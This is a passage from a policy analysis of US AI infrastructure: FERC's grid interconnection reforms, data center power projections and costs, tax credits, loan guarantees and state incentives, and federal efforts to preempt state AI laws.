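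Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash". One commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

The answers were due within 60 days, by 17 August, but operators that planned to propose new rules could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Five of them filed on Monday 16 November, the first working day after such an extension would have run out.

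Meanwhile, FERC had rejected most of an earlier PJM plan. PJM wanted to cut power to large customers in a shortage if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. Wright had hoped to move the line between federal and state authority, and that line had now delayed a plan from the grid operator with the most urgent problem.

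The November proposals are more ambitious. PJM would study new plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible customers, rules for data centers that bring their own generation, and making costs more transparent. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) called the filings "sweeping".

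If FERC approves PJM's plan in January 2027 and the first one-year review begins immediately, the review would finish in January 2028, 27 months after Wright's letter. PJM's members would then have to build any upgrades the review showed were needed. The request came from a cabinet secretary, concerned a subject the president cared about, and went to a regulator that largely agreed with Wright, so other grid reforms are unlikely to go much faster.

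### How much has been built

Nobody publishes an exact count of American AI data center capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. The United States has roughly half of the world's total data center power, and probably more of its AI data center power. If it had half of the AI total, that would be about 15 GW.

Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Getting from 15 GW to 100 GW in five years takes growth of about 46% a year. But he also reports that data center power requirements have been doubling annually. The table shows how much power data centers would need at each growth rate.

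| End of year | At 46% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 GW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 22 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 32 GW | 60 GW |
| 2028 | 47 GW | 120 GW |

The United States probably has between 20 and 30 GW now, about half of Anthropic's target. At the slower rate, the country would fall far short of the March 2025 target but come close to the July target of 50 GW in total by 2028. At the faster rate, it could meet both, though doubling gets harder as capacity grows.

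The projection for individual training sites looks worse. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips. That many H100s would need about 1.8 GW at 1.5 kilowatts each, and newer chips do the same work with less power. OpenAI's Stargate project had committed to 10 GW and had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026.

AI models have improved about as fast as Anthropic predicted. By the end of 2026 they had settled famous mathematical conjectures, although no 5 GW training site existed. Developers might have gone further with more power, and the period in which Anthropic expected powerful AI has another year to run. But the company's forecast of AI's abilities has held up better than its forecast of the electricity needed, which suggests that progress depends less on very large sites than its requests implied.

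### Is electricity the bottleneck?

Epoch AI has argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", mainly because developers can afford to pay for it. OpenAI's commitment of $500 billion for 10 GW works out at $50 billion a gigawatt. At $80 a megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $700 million.

Over five years the electricity costs $3.5 billion, or 7% of the construction cost. Paying double for power would raise a developer's total costs by less than 7%. Most factories could not afford that, so AI companies can outbid other customers and buy kinds of generation that would be too expensive for anyone else.

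Ostrovsky adds that developers can get around the grid's limits by installing gas turbines, combining solar panels with batteries, or splitting a training run among distant sites joined by fiber-optic cable. They can also use less power at peak times, which frees capacity because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at those times, the existing grid could support another 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. Stopping a training run leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

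The research firm SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic about the grid. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) say the grid cannot add capacity fast enough for AI, and they expect more than half of the data center capacity added each year to have its own power by 2028. More money also can't buy transformers if factories have no time to make them. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations, and attributes this to a shortage of electrical equipment.

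But SemiAnalysis's own figures partly support Epoch AI. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of binding orders in the supply chain for on-site power, 50% more than Anthropic's whole target. Those orders don't guarantee working power plants, and SemiAnalysis noted in an earlier article that until recently nearly every large AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power. Still, companies would not have placed the orders if they had expected to be unable to get enough power.

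Both sides could accept that the grid is a serious bottleneck for particular projects but that a lack of electricity limits the industry as a whole less. The existing grid also has some spare capacity. In a high-demand scenario from Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), obstacles such as equipment shortages and slow permits prevent much new generation from coming online by 2030. Existing gas and coal plants run more, so the data centers still get their electricity, but it is dirtier.

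The cost of delay is enough to explain the lobbying. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on chips for a one-gigawatt campus, and the chips become obsolete in five years. If they sit unpowered for a year, the company loses $6 billion of their value, more than eight times the campus's annual electricity bill. It would want faster power connections even if it didn't expect transformative AI or face competition from China.

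In the race with China, the argument's fourth premise holds only if electricity decides who is first. At present it doesn't, since China has the electricity and is still behind. Anthropic's warning that American developers might move their training to authoritarian countries is a better version of the premise, because a power shortage at home could then weaken the American lead even if China gained nothing directly. But the US government controls the export of the chips those overseas sites would need, so without building any power plants it can refuse to license the chips or demand strict security in return.

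### Who pays

The effect of data centers on household bills depends on how a region prices electricity. New data centers can lower bills if the grid has spare capacity, because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more sales. They raise bills if the utility has to build new lines and plants and charges everyone for them. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

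That may be changing. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Without them, prices might still have risen by 57% or more.

In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year, and it buys enough commitments to cover its forecast of peak demand. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that a forecast of AI demand can therefore raise household bills before any data center opens. In regions that pay generators only for the electricity they deliver, similar growth in demand does not cause the same jump in prices. Texas, which relies less on forecasts, had a much smaller price increase.

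PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $329.17 for 2026/27, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate. If a supplier passes on the whole price, a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $360 a year for capacity instead of $32, or an extra $27 a month. Data centers contributed to the increase, but so did the closure of old plants and delays in connecting new ones to the grid.

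Through these auctions, AI companies' forecasts raise costs for other people. If a developer announces five possible sites and builds one, PJM may plan for too much demand, and its customers pay for the mistake. According to Canary Media, the coal industry warned around 2000 that the internet would overwhelm the grid, but demand turned out to be less than a tenth of what it had predicted. The financial commitments that FERC wants from large customers are a good remedy because they make exaggeration expensive. They would also test how far companies believe their own forecasts.

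Pollution affects a smaller group. After xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighborhoods. The site, which opened in 122 days, is the best example of how quickly a company can get power, but it is also the best-known example of the pollution neighbors may breathe as a result.

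Local opposition has grown as more data centers are built. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, and in early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed pauses. Some counties and towns imposed temporary bans, often to allow time to write zoning rules. According to a Heatmap headline collected by the newsletter Faster, Please!, lawsuits have since claimed that such moratoria are unconstitutional.

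A one-year local ban delays a developer as long as a one-year federal review, and the White House has much less power to shorten it. Companies that use a short AI timeline to justify noisy turbines or higher electricity bills may therefore lose time overall, because the next county becomes less willing to rezone. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in *Build AI in America* by calling for prices to be kept low for other customers. A developer that pays for its own upgrades and installs proper pollution controls gives its neighbors fewer reasons to object.

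### Permitting reform without an AI forecast

Much of what the companies asked for would make sense even if AI stopped improving now. According to Works in Progress, large battery factories draw around 115 megawatts, and the first phase of TSMC's semiconductor plant in Arizona will draw 200. These factories need the same substations as data centers and wait in the same queues, as do the wind farms and gas plants that would replace aging generators.

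Waiting costs money even on an ordinary project. A 500-megawatt solar farm that runs at 25% of capacity produces about 1.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At $40 per megawatt-hour, each year in the queue means losing about $44 million worth of electricity, which other plants have to burn fuel to supply. FERC adopted a major reform in 2023 to speed up the queues, but ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026) still found serious problems. ACORE represents the renewable energy industry, which would profit from faster connections, but the long waits are easy to verify.

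This argument doesn't depend on claims about superintelligence or China, and it fits slow projects better than the race argument does. A transmission line that opens in 2036 is too late for a race that ends in 2028, but it will carry cheap power for decades. If AI demand is lower than expected, other customers can use the line, whereas they would find it much harder to use a gas plant built for a single campus with no grid connection.

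Some narrower reforms are justified. Hiring more engineers, enforcing deadlines and studying related projects together all reduce waiting without weakening environmental protection. OpenAI asked for some of these reforms, including automatic enforcement when grid operators finish their studies late. Exempting AI projects from review also saves time, but it risks damage that a review might have prevented. Only an unusual emergency would justify giving that exemption to AI projects and not to a hospital or a steel mill.

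The case for giving AI projects priority also depends on the forecast of short AI timelines. If engineers can complete 100 studies a year and ten data centers move to the front of the queue, ten other projects wait longer, and some of those may be power plants that the data centers need. FERC's proposals to study a data center together with its own generation avoid part of this problem, because the new customer brings new supply. Where capacity is fixed, supporters of priority have to explain why an AI company should connect before a factory that applied first.

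## Public money: tax credits, loans, guarantees and government purchases

Besides faster permits, which cost taxpayers little, OpenAI has asked for help that could cost them a great deal. In his March 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), government purchases and guarantees, and tax credits, loans and other "credit enhancement", meaning anything that makes lenders more willing to lend. In October he asked for a wider tax credit, and for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

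### Who loses money if a project fails

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data center and pays for it with $3 billion from shareholders and $7 billion in loans.

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends. The government pays that share even if the data center later fails, and it subsidizes every eligible project, including those that would have gone ahead anyway. A grant also costs money up front, but officials choose who gets it. Shareholders and lenders still carry the risk on the rest of the cost.

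With a government loan, taxpayers lend a company the money for a project. They get it back with interest if the project succeeds and lose whatever the company cannot repay. With a loan guarantee, a bank lends the money and the government promises to cover the bank's loss if the company defaults. A guarantee needs little or no cash at first, so politicians can easily treat it as free.

A purchase commitment, or "offtake", is a promise to buy the product, such as several years of computing time. The company can show the contract to its lenders, but it still has to build and run the data center. Taxpayers risk paying for computing that the government turns out not to need.

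Finally, a state sales-tax exemption lets the company buy servers and cooling equipment tax-free. The state gives up revenue on the first purchase and usually again whenever the company replaces its servers. OpenAI's letters did not specifically ask for the exemption, but most states already offer it.

| Instrument | OpenAI's position in March 2025 | OpenAI's request in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
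| Tax credit | Tax credits for AI infrastructure, and tax incentives in special zones | Extend the chip-factory credit to AI servers, data centers and grid components |
| Grant | None specified for data centers | Grants and cost-sharing for manufacturers |
| Loan | Loans for AI infrastructure | Loans for manufacturers and transmission lines |
| Guarantee | "Guarantees" and credit enhancement | Loan guarantees for manufacturers |
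| Purchase | Government purchases of computing power | Classified data centers, and a reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials |

### Extending the chip-factory credit

The most expensive request was probably to expand an existing tax credit. Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit in 2022 for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit originally covered 25% of eligible spending, and in 2025 Congress raised that to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, as Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to the chip supply chain, transformers and the special steel they need, AI server production, and AI data centers.

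At the current rate, a company that spent $10 billion on an eligible data center would receive

$10 billion × 0.35 = $3.5 billion.

According to PolicyRisk, a company can choose to treat the credit as a tax payment and get the money as a refund even if it owes no tax. That matters to OpenAI, which has been unprofitable. If all of its $500 billion Stargate commitment qualified, the credit would cost taxpayers $175 billion.

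If the credit covered replacement equipment, a data center could also claim it more often than a chip factory. Factory machinery often lasts for decades, whereas a leading data center replaces its servers within about three years. A company that spent $7 billion of the $10 billion on servers could claim another $2.45 billion after three years.

Congress has not moved toward this request. The two bills that Leddy describes would extend the credit to chip materials and chipmaking in space, but not to data centers. In August 2026 the Senate Finance Committee's leaders from both parties called for extending the existing credit, which excludes projects that start construction after 31 December 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* points out that a project that starts one day late gets nothing.

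In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed more than a year earlier to buy the reactor's power for 20 years, so the loan made the restart cheaper but probably did not cause it.

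### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025, nine days after Lehane's second letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* reports that she said she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for financing the company's data centers. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as suggesting a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen".

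Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. She now said that building industrial capacity required the private sector and the government to play their parts, a position too vague to rule out almost any policy.

The next day David Sacks wrote on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. Hours later Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*). On 7 November unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump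 Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, where the loan guarantees were for manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers. It is harder to reconcile with the March letter, where Lehane listed "government offtake and guarantees" and credit enhancement as ways to get enough capital into AI infrastructure. That passage began with the cost of data centers. The "guarantees" may have meant guaranteed purchases, but credit enhancement normally means making a company's debt safer. OpenAI may also have changed its mind between March and November.

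The denial also left out the tax credit, which could cost more than a guarantee. The $10 billion data center in the earlier example had $7 billion of loans. If the government guaranteed all of them, the chance of default was 10%, and lenders could recover half the money by selling the assets, the guarantee's expected cost would be $350 million, a tenth of the $3.5 billion credit. A certain default would cost as much as the credit, or more if the chips had become so outdated that lenders recovered less than half. People were angrier about the guarantee, perhaps because it sounded like the bank rescues of 2008.

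Senator Elizabeth Warren made that comparison directly in a letter of 18 November to Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, suggesting that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that taxpayers would have to step in (the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025)). Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, replies that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way that banks are. He is right that rivals could replace a failed AI developer quickly, but the danger to the economy depends more on who lent the developer money. If banks and insurers hold hundreds of billions of dollars in data center debt, a government might feel forced to rescue them even if it had not promised to.

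### Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI found a private backstop instead. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio, which a SoftBank subsidiary is developing and OpenAI wants to lease. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the guarantee would let the developer borrow on better terms (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*). By late August Nvidia had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

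Nvidia's final guarantee was $105 billion. It applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of chips are under way, and OpenAI had to promise that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so it could cover the whole guarantee with less than six months' profit. However, those profits come from the same boom, so if demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay while its own sales were falling.

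The guarantee is good evidence that a large AI project can find a backer after the government refuses. Nvidia had a reason to take the risk, because it gets much of the money back through chip sales. But it took on less than half of what the two companies first discussed, which suggests that private backers will accept only limited risk.

The campus still depends on public help. The US government controls its power supply, which Japan is paying for under a trade deal. Gardizy and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. An official who gives scarce power to one of four competitors is picking a winner, which Altman had said governments should not do.

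### Would investors have paid anyway?

A subsidy is worth its cost if it produces benefits that investors cannot capture, and if it pays for something that would not otherwise happen. Short timelines make the second condition harder to meet. If transformative AI is two or three years away and will be hugely profitable, investors should be eager to pay for it. Lehane himself wrote in March 2025 that "hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds" were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. He feared that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States moved too slowly, but that is mainly an argument for faster permits.

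Suppose a $10 billion data center will be worth $30 billion if transformative AI arrives soon and $4 billion if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, an investor breaks even when the chance of early arrival is about 23%, because 0.23 × 30 + 0.77 × 4 ≈ 10. With a 35% tax credit, the investor pays only $6.5 billion and breaks even at about 10%. The credit therefore changes the decision only for investors who put the chance between 10% and 23%. Anyone who believes the forecasts that the companies give to governments would build without the credit.

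Companies that expect short timelines may still not have enough money to build. OpenAI could be certain of its forecast and still need to borrow from people who aren't. Lehane said that raising capital is hardest for newcomers competing with established cloud companies. But a tax credit open to everyone would mostly go to the biggest spenders, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can afford to build without help.

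National security is the clearest benefit that private investors cannot capture. Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence work, saying that the government's classified systems were short of AI chips. If so, the government can buy the computing power it needs and judge the price like that of any other purchase. The shortage wouldn't justify subsidizing a commercial data center that mostly handles questions from the public.

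Shortages of equipment are a better reason for subsidies, but only to manufacturers. When factories cannot make more transformers, giving data center developers more money mainly raises the price. A loan guarantee for a new transformer factory adds supply, and it may be necessary if the owner worries that the AI boom will end before the factory has paid for itself. Lehane said that direct funding could cut lead times for grid components "from years to months". That could happen eventually, but manufacturers would have to build and equip the factories first, so the funding would do little for a race that ends in 2027. In March he had suggested using the Defense Production Act to put data centers' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'. That could work much faster, but the other customers would have to wait longer.

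A project such as a $500 billion campus could also bankrupt most firms that took it on alone, but investors can divide the risk through joint ventures, bonds and supplier guarantees like Nvidia's, and a developer can build in stages. The government has a stronger case for stepping in when a project's failure would hurt the country in ways it would not hurt investors. Sacks argued in November 2025 that the country would not suffer in this way, because other developers would take over. If he is right, the race with China is a poor reason to guarantee any single company's debts.

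### What the state exemptions have cost

The best evidence on whether public money adds investment comes from the states. Thirty-eight states had tax incentives specifically for data centers in 2026, according to News From The States' *Many states don't report losses*. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks* and the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First document that the cost has often grown far beyond early figures.

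| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million in 2026 |
| Illinois | $10 million in the program's first year | $370 million in its fourth |
| Ohio | $555 million in 2024 | $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million forecast for 2025 | More than $1 billion in 2025 |
| Virginia | About $100 million a year forecast | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |

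Georgia's later figure was also soon out of date. The state now expects the exemption to cost $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026, with local governments losing $1.1 billion, according to a Good Jobs First release reprinted in AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*. Fourteen states with exemptions do not publish their full annual losses.

The main objection to these figures is that they are not really losses. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a National Taxpayers Union paper, Walczak argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment businesses use to make it, because otherwise the same product is taxed several times on its way to the customer. Walczak counts 46 states that either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Servers are production equipment too, but data centers usually have to promise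 investment or jobs to get an exemption that factories get automatically.

This is a good argument about tax design, and it means "lost revenue" overstates how much special treatment data centers receive. But it would be equally good if AI were fifty years away, so it doesn't support the claim that the race with China requires tax breaks. A state also can't use it to estimate how much more a company will build in return for the exemption.

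Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, estimated for Georgia's state auditor how much data center construction the state's tax exemption had caused. Their statistical model used data on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption and on data centers in all 50 states, and it accounted for competing exemptions nearby. They concluded that the exemption caused 30% of data center construction in Georgia and that the rest would have happened anyway. A 2022 evaluation had assumed 90%, based on a study from Virginia.

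The new estimate is more consistent with older research. In 2018 the W.E. Upjohn Institute estimated that between 75% and 98% of companies that received state and local incentives would have made the same choice without them, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). Walczak's history of Virginia is evidence that incentives can affect these choices. In the late 2000s the state was losing projects to North Carolina and elsewhere despite its excellent internet connections, and it recovered after introducing an exemption.

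Both findings could be right, because an exemption can more easily change where a data center is built than whether it is built. If Georgia wins a project that would have gone to Virginia, Georgia gains investment without adding to the U.S. total. For a national race, the share of construction that state exemptions add is therefore probably well below 30%.

Even if 30% of the spending eligible for a 35% federal credit happened only because of the credit, taxpayers would pay $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending to get $3 billion of additional data centers, which the government could buy outright for less. A larger subsidy should change more decisions than a sales-tax exemption does, so the true share might be higher, but it would have to exceed 35% before the credit cost less than the investment it added.

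### Jobs

Justice and Shepherd attribute about 8,500 construction jobs and 1,600 permanent jobs to Georgia's exemption in fiscal 2025. That year the state gave up $474 million and got back about $42 million in extra tax revenue, or nine cents on the dollar. They also estimate that through 2030 each dollar of lost revenue adds $2.86 to the state's economy, while a dollar spent on public services would add $1.32.

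The $2.86 figure probably makes the exemption look better than it is. It comes from an input-output model, which traces how spending passes from one industry to another. The economist Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that such models effectively assume every new position is a new job for the region. But an electrician who works on a data center might otherwise have wired a hospital.

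Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* avoids this problem by comparing places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects and found that a first large data center brought roughly 100 to 200 jobs to a typical county, with no change in wages and a 2% to 5% rise in house prices. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and also found lasting employment gains, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices.

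Bahar and Wright also found that incentives made up only about 2% of construction investment in counties with "hyperscale" data centers, the kind that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build for themselves. These companies chose sites for their power, land and fiber connections. Where landlords built data centers to rent out, the share was 62%, but those data centers created fewer kinds of jobs. State tax breaks therefore seem least likely to change decisions about the data centers that matter most for frontier AI.

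### States change their minds

In 2026 legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, and eight states passed one, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programs. Virginia kept its exemption but approved the first statewide tax on the electricity data centers use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Washington's governor has proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centers, a change his office expects to raise more than $25 million a year (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

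Losing a tax exemption could raise a data center project's costs by more than 7%, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). Leaving the chips without power for a year costs more, so a developer in a hurry should prefer a site with electricity now, even if its servers are taxed, to a tax-free site with a year's wait for power. States with spare power therefore have the least need to offer exemptions, and the repeals will test how much the exemptions mattered.

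### If transformative AI is late

Suppose governments commit money because they expect transformative AI by 2028, but it arrives in 2036. The money spent on tax credits and grants is gone, but governments owe nothing more. The lasting value of that spending depends on what it helped to build. A factory that makes electrical transformers can supply the rest of the grid, while the chips in a data center will be obsolete long before 2036. The existing tax credit's deadline for starting construction also limits the cost.

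Loans and guarantees look like the cheapest forms of support if the forecast is right, but they become expensive if it is wrong. If AI revenue comes years later than expected, developers may be unable to repay their debts, and their old chips would sell for little. Lenders normally protect themselves by lending to unrelated borrowers, but that doesn't work here because a delay in AI could bankrupt many developers at once. Taxpayers would also gain little if the forecast came true, since a guarantee earns at most a fee. The sovereign wealth fund that Lehane supported could own shares and keep part of the profit, although it would also lose money if AI were late.

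A government that has promised to buy computing power can still use it for ordinary work, but a ten-year contract could leave it paying for outdated chips. Shorter contracts reduce that risk but are less useful to a developer trying to borrow. A reserve of copper and aluminum is easier to undo, because the government can sell the metal.

Unlike guarantees, state tax exemptions cost the government less if the boom fades, because companies buy fewer servers. They cost the most when companies keep building, as in Texas, where the 2025 bill was about eight times the forecast. Virginia's exemption lasts until 2035, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, long enough for a data center that opens now to replace its servers about three times. Many incentive agreements let a state reclaim money from companies that miss job or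 investment targets, but states rarely do so, according to the real estate firm Kidder Mathews' *Fifty-Seven Jobs*.

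## Overriding state AI laws and keeping federal rules light

Many states that gave data centers tax breaks have also passed laws regulating AI. Lobbying fifty legislatures is slow, so companies have asked the federal government to override the AI laws all at once.

### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

The first proposal in Lehane's March 2025 letter was that federal law should preempt state AI laws. He counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and warned that a patchwork of state laws risked "bogging down innovation". He argued that China would benefit, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and because some of the laws might leave American developers with worse training data.

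In return for relief, companies would voluntarily share what they knew about their models' abilities and risks with the federal government through a single office at the Commerce Department, and federal agencies would set up secure places to test models. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant that protection. Google also asked the White House that month to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models.

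The point about enforcement is true, but it applies equally to federal law, since the federal government would also find it easier to enforce a safety rule against OpenAI than against Moonshot in Beijing. It is therefore an argument for fewer rules of any kind, not for replacing fifty sets of state rules with one federal set.

The 781 bills were also only proposals. Lehane's one example of a state rule on frontier model security was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. The exchange would have taken away states' power to regulate the participating companies' model security, while giving the federal government information but no new power to stop a dangerous model.

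### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Republican leaders and technology trade groups said the freeze would help American companies outcompete Chinese ones, according to GigaLaw's *Senate Drops Provision Limiting State Laws on AI for 10 Years*. But the freeze would have covered far more than frontier AI, including state rules on software that screens job applicants.

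Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to enforce the freeze by barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the freeze to five years and let states regulate children's online safety and the use of artists' likenesses. Opponents replied that even the weaker version would restrict states while the technology was changing quickly and Congress had regulated little beyond sexually explicit deepfakes (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

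The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, StateScoop reported. The count overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

Three weeks later, the White House's AI Action Plan took up the idea of tying federal funding to states' AI rules. It told agencies with AI-related funds to consider each state's "regulatory climate" and to limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws, but didn't explain how to distinguish them from burdensome ones. The plan set no end date and offered states no federal protections in return.

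Republicans tried again that November, hoping to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", but John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the idea controversial (Fox News, *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*). Congress left preemption out of the bill.

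### The executive order and Colorado

Trump's order, signed on 11 December 2025, has no expiry date. Its task force has the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could lose the broadband money that remains from their share after they have paid for building networks.

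Its exemptions for child safety, most data center rules, and state governments' own use of AI apply only to the bill that the president's advisers draft for Congress. The task force can still sue over a state law in any of these areas if it finds a legal argument.

On 20 March 2026, the advisers' proposal asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. Courts would decide whether it does, and the statement would give them the agency's opinion but no new statute to apply.

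xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

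It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, because Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law and the legislature had already postponed it. The change also had little to do with the race with China.

### Two House bills

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft on 4 June 2026, was the first of these attempts to offer detailed federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they proposed safety disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification of developers' safety work. The sponsors wrote that a policy for such a transformative technology would last only "if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

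The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development, but not its use, for three years. It would have blocked California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the draft would have overridden some state rules without putting federal ones in their place. This was Bullock's main objection in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

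*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced seven weeks later by three Republicans and three Democrats, narrowed the ban but dropped its expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

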